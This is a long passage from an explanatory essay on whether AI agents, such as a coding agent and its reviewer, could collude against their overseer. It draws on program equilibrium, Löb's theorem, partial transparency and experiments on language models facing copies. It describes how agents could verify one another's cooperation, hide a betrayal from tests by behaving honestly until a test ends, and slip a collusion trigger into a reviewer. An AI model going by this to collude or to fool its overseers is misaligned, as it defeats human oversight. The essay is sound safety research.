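Rivalry is not essential to the result. In the main model, the agents and the person all receive the same payoff, but the agents are uncertain what it will be and the person sometimes makes mistakes. Waiting then has a cost, because the person may reject a good action. Suppose an agent's beliefs about the value of its action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if

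|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait. Two such agents might have actions that are worth 0.15 more together than the sum of their separate values. If one acts, the other expects its own action to add 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts without asking.

Agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible in a group of any size if the values of their actions add up, with no bonus or penalty for combining them. Agrawal and colleagues show that even slight departures from this condition can break the guarantee. Their model leaves out communication and learning, which could make the problem better or worse.

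Each country's system acts because it doubts that the other will wait, so the two are not colluding when they both act. Either would wait if it could confirm that the other would too. Reading the other's code could provide that confirmation, but Yudkowsky expects AIs to use this same ability against people.

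## How can programs that read each other's code reach an agreement?

Programs that read each other's code can reach an agreement without exchanging messages, because each can make its choice depend on what the other's code does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the coding agent and the reviewer, each did better by reporting the other, whatever the other did. But this assumes the other's choice is fixed. If the reviewer's program reads the coder's program before deciding, a coder that switches from silence to reporting may also change what the reviewer does, so switching may not benefit the coder.

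The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out the standard model in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other program and outputs an action, and the players get the usual payoffs for those two actions. A player might be a developer deciding how an agent will behave, or an agent that writes a short program and lets it make the decision. Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the two players' payoffs when the first submits program p and the second submits program q. The pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

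U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p

U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q

A pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program. Two programs that always report form one, for example, because each ignores what it reads and neither player gains by switching. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any pair of fixed actions that is a Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when programs play it. Letting programs read each other's code therefore adds new equilibria without removing the old ones.

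As before, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means reporting the other agent. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that makes cooperation stable is CliqueBot. If the other program's text is identical to its own, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

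When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If the coder submits anything else, the reviewer's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. The coder then gets −1 if its new program cooperates and 0 if it defects, so even its best alternative earns two points less than CliqueBot. CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text for the comparison, but programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

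CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares programs' text rather than their behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the original will defect against a copy with an added comment, even though comments have no effect when a program runs. Two versions in different programming languages would also defect against each other. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and an overseer could break their agreement by changing one character in one program.

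Copies of one AI model partly avoid this problem because their weights are identical. But if one copy is a coder and another is a reviewer, they have different prompts and tools, so a comparison of the complete agents would not find a match. They would have to compare only their weights, and even if those matched, a prompt could still instruct one of them to report the other.

### Running the other program

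In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program that looks at what the other program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on this proposal. With a small probability e, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies what the other program does.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each level has a probability e of stopping the chain, so the chain averages 1/e levels. With e = 0.05, it averages 20 levels and runs past 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The innermost program cooperates and every level above it copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate.

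A program that always defects earns little, because the simulating program cooperates with it only with a small probability e. The defector earns 3e on average, which is 0.15 when e = 0.05, compared with 2 for cooperating.

Programs that cooperate some of the time do no better. In this game a player's payoff is three times the probability that the other cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability q. The simulating program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, so the player expects

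3(e + (1 − e)q) − q = 3e + (2 − 3e)q

If e is below 2/3, the payoff rises steadily from 3e for a program that always defects to 2 for one that always cooperates. No program can earn more than 2 by deviating, so two simulating programs form a program equilibrium.

The calculation assumes that the other program behaves in the simulation as it will in the real game. This holds in the theory because the program receives the same input both times. An AI agent that could distinguish a simulation from the real decision might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

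Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those has two more. At e = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They show that without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot sustain every agreement that programs comparing each other's text can.

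### Proving that the other program will cooperate

The third program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one that shows the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.

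No program can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. An opponent therefore can't get the 3 points for defecting alone and gets at most 2.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it may seem that both searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty members what the two programs would do, and about 95% predicted defection.

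The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, any proof system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove the statement S itself. Even a system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove such a claim about a statement it can't prove.

For two copies of DupocBot, let S be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". The argument then has four steps:

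1. If S has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot's search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate. So if S has such a proof, S is true.
2. Step 1 follows from DupocBot's code alone, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the proof system can therefore prove S.
4. If k is large enough, the proof of S fits within the limit. Both copies find it and cooperate.

Löb's original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, so step 4 needs a version that does, which Critch proved in 2016.

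The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true", which logicians know how to construct. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. So if L has a proof, S has one too. We already know that if S has a proof, S is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, S is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true.

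DupocBot can cooperate with a program that is not a copy of it and uses a different method. It cooperates with the simulating program if it finds a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, and the simulating program is sure to cooperate if DupocBot does. The statement that the simulating program cooperates is therefore again true if it has a proof, and Löb's theorem implies that it has one, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that these two programs and two other proof-based designs all cooperate with one another, given suitable settings. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Colluders who use any of these four designs therefore do not have to agree on one in advance.

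The programs do have to be readable. If DupocBot can't find a short enough proof that another program will cooperate with it, it defects, even if that program would have cooperated. This need for readability may help the overseer, because code that an agent makes easy for a partner to analyse may also be easier for an auditor to analyse.

### Why giving the benefit of the doubt backfires

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, and cooperates if it doesn't find one. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. The argument is the same as before, except that S is now "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". A proof of S would make S true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of S. Both programs find it and defect.

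Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. They considered a symmetry argument that if the two programs are mirror images, they should make opposite choices, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates because CupodBot would then have exploited it. This was not a proof because swapping the two actions in the programs did not swap them inside the proof system.

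Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026 by building a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Its axioms state that one action is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the actions throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Whenever DupocBot's search succeeds, the mirrored search succeeds too, so the symmetry argument works and the conjecture is true for this system at every value of k. The researchers also checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

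With large enough search limits, the payoffs are as follows, with the coder's first:

| | Reviewer uses DupocBot | Reviewer uses CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Coder uses DupocBot | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Coder uses CupodBot | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The coder and the reviewer each earn three points more with DupocBot than with CupodBot, whichever program the other uses. If these were the only two programs available, both would choose DupocBot and stay silent. Self-interest would therefore lead them to collude, whereas in the original game it led each agent to report the other, which protected the overseer.

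Even experts can get these outcomes wrong. Critch and colleagues also described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Their answer to an exercise marked "easy" was that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every program if its search limit is large enough. Suppose there is a proof that it defects. In logic, an "if" statement is true when its condition is false, so "if this program cooperates, the other defects" is then provable too, whatever the other does. The program finds a proof of this statement and defects. A proof of its defection would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. An overseer with the complete code of both programs could make the same mistake.

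### Which agreements are possible?

Mutual silence is only one of the agreements that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which describes all of them. In the form that Cooper and colleagues give, players can obtain a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that the players could get them on average by each choosing actions independently, possibly at random.
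- Each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum, which is the best it can do when the others choose their strategies to hold its payoff down as far as possible.

In the game between the coder and the reviewer, each agent's guaranteed minimum is 0, because an agent that reports gets at least 0 whatever its partner does. The agents could therefore sustain a very unequal bargain. Suppose the coder always stays silent and the reviewer stays silent half the time, so that the coder gets 0.5 on average and the reviewer gets 2.5. Each agent submits a program that plays its part if the other's program matches the agreed text and reports if it doesn't. An agent that submits any other program gets at most 0, so the coder does better by accepting 0.5.

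The theorem's conditions protect only the players. The overseer and the software's users aren't players, so an agreement that harms them can still meet the conditions. For example, a price-fixing agreement among sellers can meet them however much it costs customers.

Similar folk theorems exist for games that the same players repeat many times, where the threat of future punishment deters them from breaking an agreement. Programs that read each other's code don't need to meet again, because the punishment takes place in the same encounter. Eric Drexler proposes preventing collusion partly by avoiding repeated interactions between AI systems, but that safeguard would not work on agents that could read and trust each other's code.

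### Would this work for real AI agents?

In its simplest form, DupocBot's search is very slow because it tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Running such searches would have been impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems to work out what their proof-based programs would do.

But agents that wanted to collude could skip this search. Critch and colleagues note that if the programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The agents could send each other the proof along with their code. AI systems are also becoming good at writing such proofs. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean that Duclaux and colleagues produced in about two months. The effort of finding a proof is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2022,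 at least for short programs.

Some outcomes are still unknown because a program's choice may depend on whether another program's search for a proof fails, and proving that no proof of up to k characters exists can take more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues analysed their main set of eight programs under both possible answers to an open problem of this kind, because two of the matchups depend on it.

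Agents may also fail to reach a collusive equilibrium when one exists, because mutual reporting is still an equilibrium. In the same set of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperate, in another both always defect, and in the third they both cooperate with probability 11/18. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations in a version with ten programs. This is some evidence that the collusive equilibrium is easier to reach, but the result depends on which programs the researchers included, and they took several from earlier work on how programs can cooperate.

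The most serious objection is that AI agents are mostly neural networks. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible to prove what a large network will output. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that a network can extract very little information from another network's weights, partly because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. An agent could simulate the other without understanding its weights, but it would need a copy of them and enough computing power to run them. An agent that reaches the other only over the internet has neither.

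Critch and colleagues expect their results to extend beyond formal logic to any agents that can reason about their own reasoning and the resources it uses. They also show that neither program has to prove that the other is certain to cooperate. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time. At q = 0.9, that is 80%. But each program still has to prove something about the other's probability of cooperating, and nobody has shown how to prove this about a large language model.

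A language model could instead write a short program and let it make the decision. The other agent would then have only a page of code to read. But that agent would also need to know that the code controls the outcome, and that the model has no other way to report it. The theory assumes both. A shared computer system that both agents trust might guarantee them, but simply sending the code in a message would not.

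### Language models in games with visible code

Early attempts to play these games went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have since made it much easier to write and understand such programs.

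Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models can tell how a program will behave from its code. They gave models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed comments and informative class names. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was following the programs' logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name. However, an opponent that always cooperates is an easy case. An agent deciding whether to trust a partner would have to predict how that partner responds to the agent's own program.

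The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and between stages the agents could read the program their opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. From the second stage on, about 90% of the strategies showed some reaction to the opponent's last program.

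This was mostly not program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense, though. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to rely on simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. Each stage lasted ten rounds, so these rules could sustain cooperation without reading code. The experiment shows that models can write programs that respond to an opponent's code, but not that they would use this ability to enforce a one-time agreement.

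Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate which type of agent would spread in the long run. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents that only maximised their scores took over.

Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's code. This worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The experiment shows that models can use code to coordinate. But the players in such games mostly want the same outcome, so it provides little evidence about agents that would gain by betraying each other.

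Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player decides whether to share a sum of money equally or take all of it, and its strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and worked out what the deciding player would do. Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including a copy of itself. The winner was "share if and only if the other would share with this strategy". Eight of the nine strategies shared with it, while five shared with the strategy that always shares and only one shared with the strategy that always takes.

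When the winning strategy meets its own copy, its rule allows either both players to share or both to take. A formal program needs Löb's theorem or a simulation to determine which happens, but the language model simply picked the outcome in which both share. Plain-language strategies also still work after rewording, which would defeat CliqueBot. However, the model sometimes misclassifies a cooperative strategy as hostile. With a sum of 60, a player loses about five times as much by being denied a share as by giving one, so it is important for a strategy to be easy to understand.

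This resembles how AI agents might collude more closely than a search through formal proofs does, because a prompt is also a strategy written in plain language. But Glass's players could rely on a neutral interpreter to apply every strategy as it understood it. Two colluding agents would have to interpret each other's prompts themselves, and neither could be sure that the other would follow its prompt. They would also rarely see each other's complete prompts, so their ability to collude would depend on how much they could learn from the parts they did see.

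## How much must agents know about one another before they collude?

Agents may need to know very little about one another to collude. The results so far assumed that each program could read all of the other's code. Two AI agents that work together usually know much less, perhaps only that they share a base model, or how the other answered a few questions.

Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to this case, which they call partial transparency. Each program receives a belief instead of the other player's code. The belief lists the programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the map always gives the true program a probability of 1, transparency is full. If it produces the same belief whatever the other player submits, the belief carries no information about that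 program, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

A program that receives a belief works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a fixed level called its caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if these probabilities add up to 85%, and defects if they add up to 75%.

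This weakens the guarantee that protected DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that the other program will. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the candidates on its list, and the actual opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

### When nobody can notice a betrayal

Some information is useless for collusion. Suppose the coding agent can replace its program with one that reports the reviewer, and the reviewer can't tell the two programs apart. The reviewer's program receives the same belief as before, so it still stays silent. The coding agent now gets 3 instead of 2, so mutual silence was not an equilibrium.

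Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if this kind of replacement is always possible. For every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, there must be a substitute program that

1. produces the same belief in the other player's program as the original does, and
2. takes the chosen action when it receives that belief.

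They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (those in which no player picks a program at random) have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. One direction follows from the coder's argument above. Each player could switch to any action without changing the other's response, so in equilibrium each must already be choosing its best reply. The other direction has the same proof as under full transparency, because programs with fixed actions ignore their beliefs. In the game between the coder and the reviewer, the only remaining pure equilibrium outcome is that both report.

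In this particular game, both players report in every pure equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. If the coder has them, it reports. The reviewer would then get −1 for staying silent and can get at least 0 by always reporting, so it reports too.

In black-box testing, one agent puts questions to another and sees only the answers. A coder could send a reviewer 50 test cases and find that it stays silent in all of them. But a reviewer that would report the real case could also stay silent in all 50. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter betrayal only if the tested program can't tell the real case from a test. Overseers face the same problem, since a colluding agent that recognises a test can behave honestly until it is over.

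### The threshold experiment

The theorem covers information that reveals nothing useful about behaviour. To study what happens when information is useful but incomplete, Duclaux and colleagues used their main set of eight programs and blurred each program's identity. The more closely another program resembles the true one, the more probability it receives. If d(p, q) is the distance between programs p and q, and p is the program submitted, then

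probability given to q ∝ exp(−d(p, q) / T)

where T controls the amount of blurring. They measured distance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight programs p and q would treat differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

Blurring can stop two copies of DupocBot from colluding. With the behavioural measure and T = 1, each copy assigns 67% probability to the other being DupocBot and another 10% or so to two other programs it would cooperate with, making 77% in total. The copies cooperate with a caution of 0.7 but defect with a caution of 0.8, even though they are identical.

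To compare the two measures, the researchers calculated a transparency level t, the share of the uncertainty about the other program that a signal removes on average:

t = 1 − (uncertainty after the signal) / (uncertainty before it)

With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

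The researchers tried 101 transparency levels from 0 to 1 at each level of caution. Each time, they listed all the equilibria and then simulated which one a population would reach, using replicator dynamics. In this standard model of evolution, programs meet at random and

growth of a program's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

The simulations started from random mixtures of the eight programs.

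Cooperation appeared abruptly. At a caution of 0.8 with the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The thresholds for full cooperation were as follows:

| Caution | Threshold, behavioural measure | Threshold, syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
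| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Programs that require certainty before they cooperate need full transparency, but those that cooperate on a balance of probabilities need very little information. A level of 0.14 leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among six programs instead of eight. Syntactic signals have lower thresholds than the other kind up to a caution of 0.7 and higher ones at 0.8 and 0.9, so neither kind is always more dangerous.

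With the behavioural measure, populations never settled in three narrow ranges of transparency below the thresholds, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution of 0.8. Four programs kept replacing one another there, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time in the long run.

More seriously, the thresholds depend on the open problem about proof length that left two matchups undecided under full transparency. In both, DupocBot can cooperate only if it finds a short enough proof that its own search would fail against a program that always defects. The table assumes the proof is too long. If it is short enough, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, separated by gaps where full cooperation is impossible. Giving agents less information could then move them from a gap into a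 range where they can collude.

The simulations also model a population that changes over many encounters. They would fit a market in which developers copy whichever agents do best, but they are less informative about two agents that meet once. Two such agents could still both defect, because mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every transparency level.

### A single number for similarity

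*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model in which each player submits a policy that receives only one number, a noisy measure of how much the two players' policies differ. A simple policy cooperates if that number is no more than a threshold θ.

The main example is the game between the coder and the reviewer, with 1 added to every payoff. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each player from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If both players choose θ = 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and each gets 3.

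Suppose the coder tries to defect a little more often by lowering its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half. The gap is now x. The coder cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, but the reviewer also sees a larger difference and cooperates with probability 1 − x. In this game a player's payoff is 1, plus three times the other's probability of cooperating, minus its own probability, so the coder gets

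1 + 3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 3 − x

A player that becomes less cooperative also becomes less similar to the other player, and so loses x. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, so both players choosing θ = 1 is an equilibrium.

How often the players cooperate depends heavily on the kind of noise. Oesterheld and colleagues also studied bell-shaped noise in a game where the gain from mutual cooperation is half as large. In any equilibrium of that game, the threshold is at or below the noise's most common value, so if the noise is normally distributed, each player cooperates at most half the time.

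They also prove that one number can be as useful to the players as the complete code. For any outcome that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure can be as crude as a yes or no for whether the other player submitted the agreed policy.

This suggests that the thresholds in the table need careful reading. If each of the eight programs learned only whether the other was DupocBot, the signal's transparency level, averaged over all eight, would be just 0.18. Yet two DupocBots would be certain about each other and would cooperate even at a caution of 1, where the blurred signals had to reveal everything. A player that switched to another program would lose its partner's cooperation. A small amount of information can therefore be enough if it separates a willing partner from programs that would betray it.

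Finding these agreements is harder than proving they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeatedly adjusting each network to do its best against the other. In 26 runs starting from random networks, the pairs generally ended up defecting against each other. A network benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if the other network already does the same, so neither had a reason to start.

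The researchers next trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents before training the networks against each other. With this preparation, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 was −2.77, on a scale where mutual defection scores −5 and full cooperation −1. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the preparation but partly unlearned this once they trained against each other. Competitive training alone is therefore unlikely to produce this kind of collusion, but training agents to work well with their own copies might.

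### Language models that face a copy

Language models already respond to claims about how similar another agent is to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other player got none.

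When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The ninth, the much older GPT-4o, chose more or less at random. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of those eight always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, but most of these differences are too large to be chance.

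The switching point is roughly what an agent would choose by comparing expected payoffs. Suppose both agents plan to defect, and there is a chance b that if one switches to cooperation, the other will too. Switching earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so switching is better when b is above one half. Kundu and colleagues use this reasoning to define an equilibrium in which each agent expects similar agents to copy its changes of plan. When similarity exceeds one half in this game, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium in which both agents follow the same strategy. The threshold is three-quarters if an agent instead assumes that a partner that doesn't match it will do the opposite.

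The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. An automated judge found that the models nearly always cited their own gain and rarely the good of both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning included the idea that similar agents will reach the same decision. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, had reasons that were mostly about the group and the task.

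However, many of the models responded to the score even when it was meaningless. Five were told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and only two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, generally treated it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A false claim of similarity might therefore be enough to start a collusive arrangement. But a dishonest agent could also use such a claim to exploit its partner, so agents that trust these claims should make poor long-term colluders.

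The models also gave high scores when they judged similarity themselves. Kundu and colleagues showed each of five models, from four developers, another model's answers and reasoning on four sets of test questions and asked for a similarity score. All the scores were above 60%, even on a set of very hard questions where the models' answers often differed. When the models then played using scores of this kind, they obtained 40% to 80% of the possible gain from cooperating, depending on the questions and on what the judge had seen.

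In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026), seven leading models made more than 200,000 decisions and cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched. Using models from different developers therefore gives an overseer little protection against collusion if the models still expect one another to reason alike.

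Telling models only that they face a copy has a less consistent effect. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players ran the same model. They scored the models from 0, for the worst symmetric equilibrium, to 1, for the best joint outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. The study doesn't describe a comparison with models that weren't told, so we can't tell how much knowing about the copy affected these scores. Several open-weight models did very badly in games where the players have to choose different actions, because copies tend to make the same choice.

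Cooperation was also weaker in groups. When the open-weight models played in teams with three possible actions, nearly all scored below zero in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost. Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity scores produced much less cooperation with more than two players.

More capable models may be more inclined to cooperate with agents like themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, under which similarity is a reason to cooperate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such reasoning is the rational approach for an agent that models itself as part of the world it is predicting, though causal decision theorists disagree.

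### What does not carry over to real models

The exact thresholds don't apply to real AI agents. In the experiment, every program had the full list of eight possibilities, and the researchers treated all eight as equally likely. Nobody can list all the agents a coding agent might meet, so nobody can calculate its transparency level. A language model also has no fixed caution setting. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to lead to more collusion in leading language models too, but they haven't tested this.

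The tests on language models have the opposite weakness, because they use real models but put them in abstract games where cooperation harms no overseer. A model that cooperates for points might refuse to hide another agent's faulty code, or it might collude more readily in a long task where it has other reasons to help. Kundu and colleagues mostly used smaller, cheaper models and set reasoning effort to low where they could control it.

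The two bodies of work also describe different routes to collusion. In the theory of programs, the person choosing a program wants to know whether they would gain by betraying the other player. Knowing that the other agent runs on the same base model doesn't help them much, because its prompt may differ. In the language-model tests, the agent itself decides, and many models cooperate because they expect a similar agent to reach the same conclusion. Preventing agents from reading one another's code would block the first route, but the second requires only that an agent believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other reasons the same way.

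## What can an auditor learn from source code and weights?

An auditor can often read the agents' programs, whereas agents in the similarity experiments had to guess how their partners would behave. Reading a scaffold can reveal an instruction to collude, as well as conditions that would let agents collude without one. It reveals much less about what a trained model will do.

### Reading the scaffold

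In the code-review example, an auditor would first search the reviewer's prompt for anything that makes its verdict depend on who wrote a change. "Approve if the author is agent 7" is easy to spot. "Do not delay trusted contributors" looks harmless on its own, but a second file might list agent 7 as the only trusted contributor. The auditor therefore also has to check the files and settings that each prompt draws on.

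The auditor would then list every place that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a shared memory file, though even this list may have gaps. It is more useful than a list of official message channels, because agents may improvise others, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store.

An auditor can also find gaps in logging by reading the code, before anything goes wrong. If a scaffold saves the reviewer's verdicts but not the messages the reviewer received, nobody will later be able to tell a collusive approval from a careless one.

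The coding and reviewing agents may share code from the same supplier. This is normal in software and, by itself, only weak evidence of collusion. But one change to the shared code could alter both agents at once, and the company running them might never have read that code.

### Why no tool can check every program

No tool can correctly determine for every program whether it would ever collude, however useful one would be to an auditor with thousands of scaffolds to read. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no general procedure can sort every program correctly into the two groups.

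The argument for collusion is short. Suppose the tool exists, and take any program M. Now write a reviewer that handles its nth pull request as follows:

1. Run M for n steps.
2. If M has finished by then, approve anything that agent 7 submits.
3. Otherwise, review the change honestly.

The reviewer starts colluding when M finishes, and never colludes if M runs forever. We could therefore use the tool's verdict on the reviewer to determine whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, because somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the predicted behavior.

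Watching the reviewer would not settle the matter either. If M takes a billion steps, nearly a billion honest verdicts come first.

Auditors can refuse to approve programs that are too hard to check, so they do not need a tool that works on every program. If a reviewer applies a fixed rule to ten yes-or-no facts about a change, there are only 1,024 possible cases, and a computer can check them all. An overseer could also require a machine-checked proof that the verdict never depends on who wrote the change. This would exclude some honest programs, but AI systems are making such proofs much easier to write.

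Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size that accepts inputs of limited length, because the number of possible inputs is finite and an auditor could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 fragments. The auditor needs a faster method, and nobody has found one that works for large language models.

### Pricing programs with no agreement in the code

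Pricing software shows how collusion can develop in a program whose source code is entirely innocent. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every situation s and price a. The value is its estimate of the profit it will make from now on if it charges a in situation s. After each round, it updates one entry:

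Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) Q_old(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q_old(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the seller has just made, and s′ is the situation it now faces. The maximum is over all the prices a′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate, and δ sets how much the seller values future profits. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old value is 5. If the seller makes a profit of 0.3 and the best value in the new situation is 5.2, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The seller usually charges the price with the highest value. It sometimes tries a random price, but less often over time.

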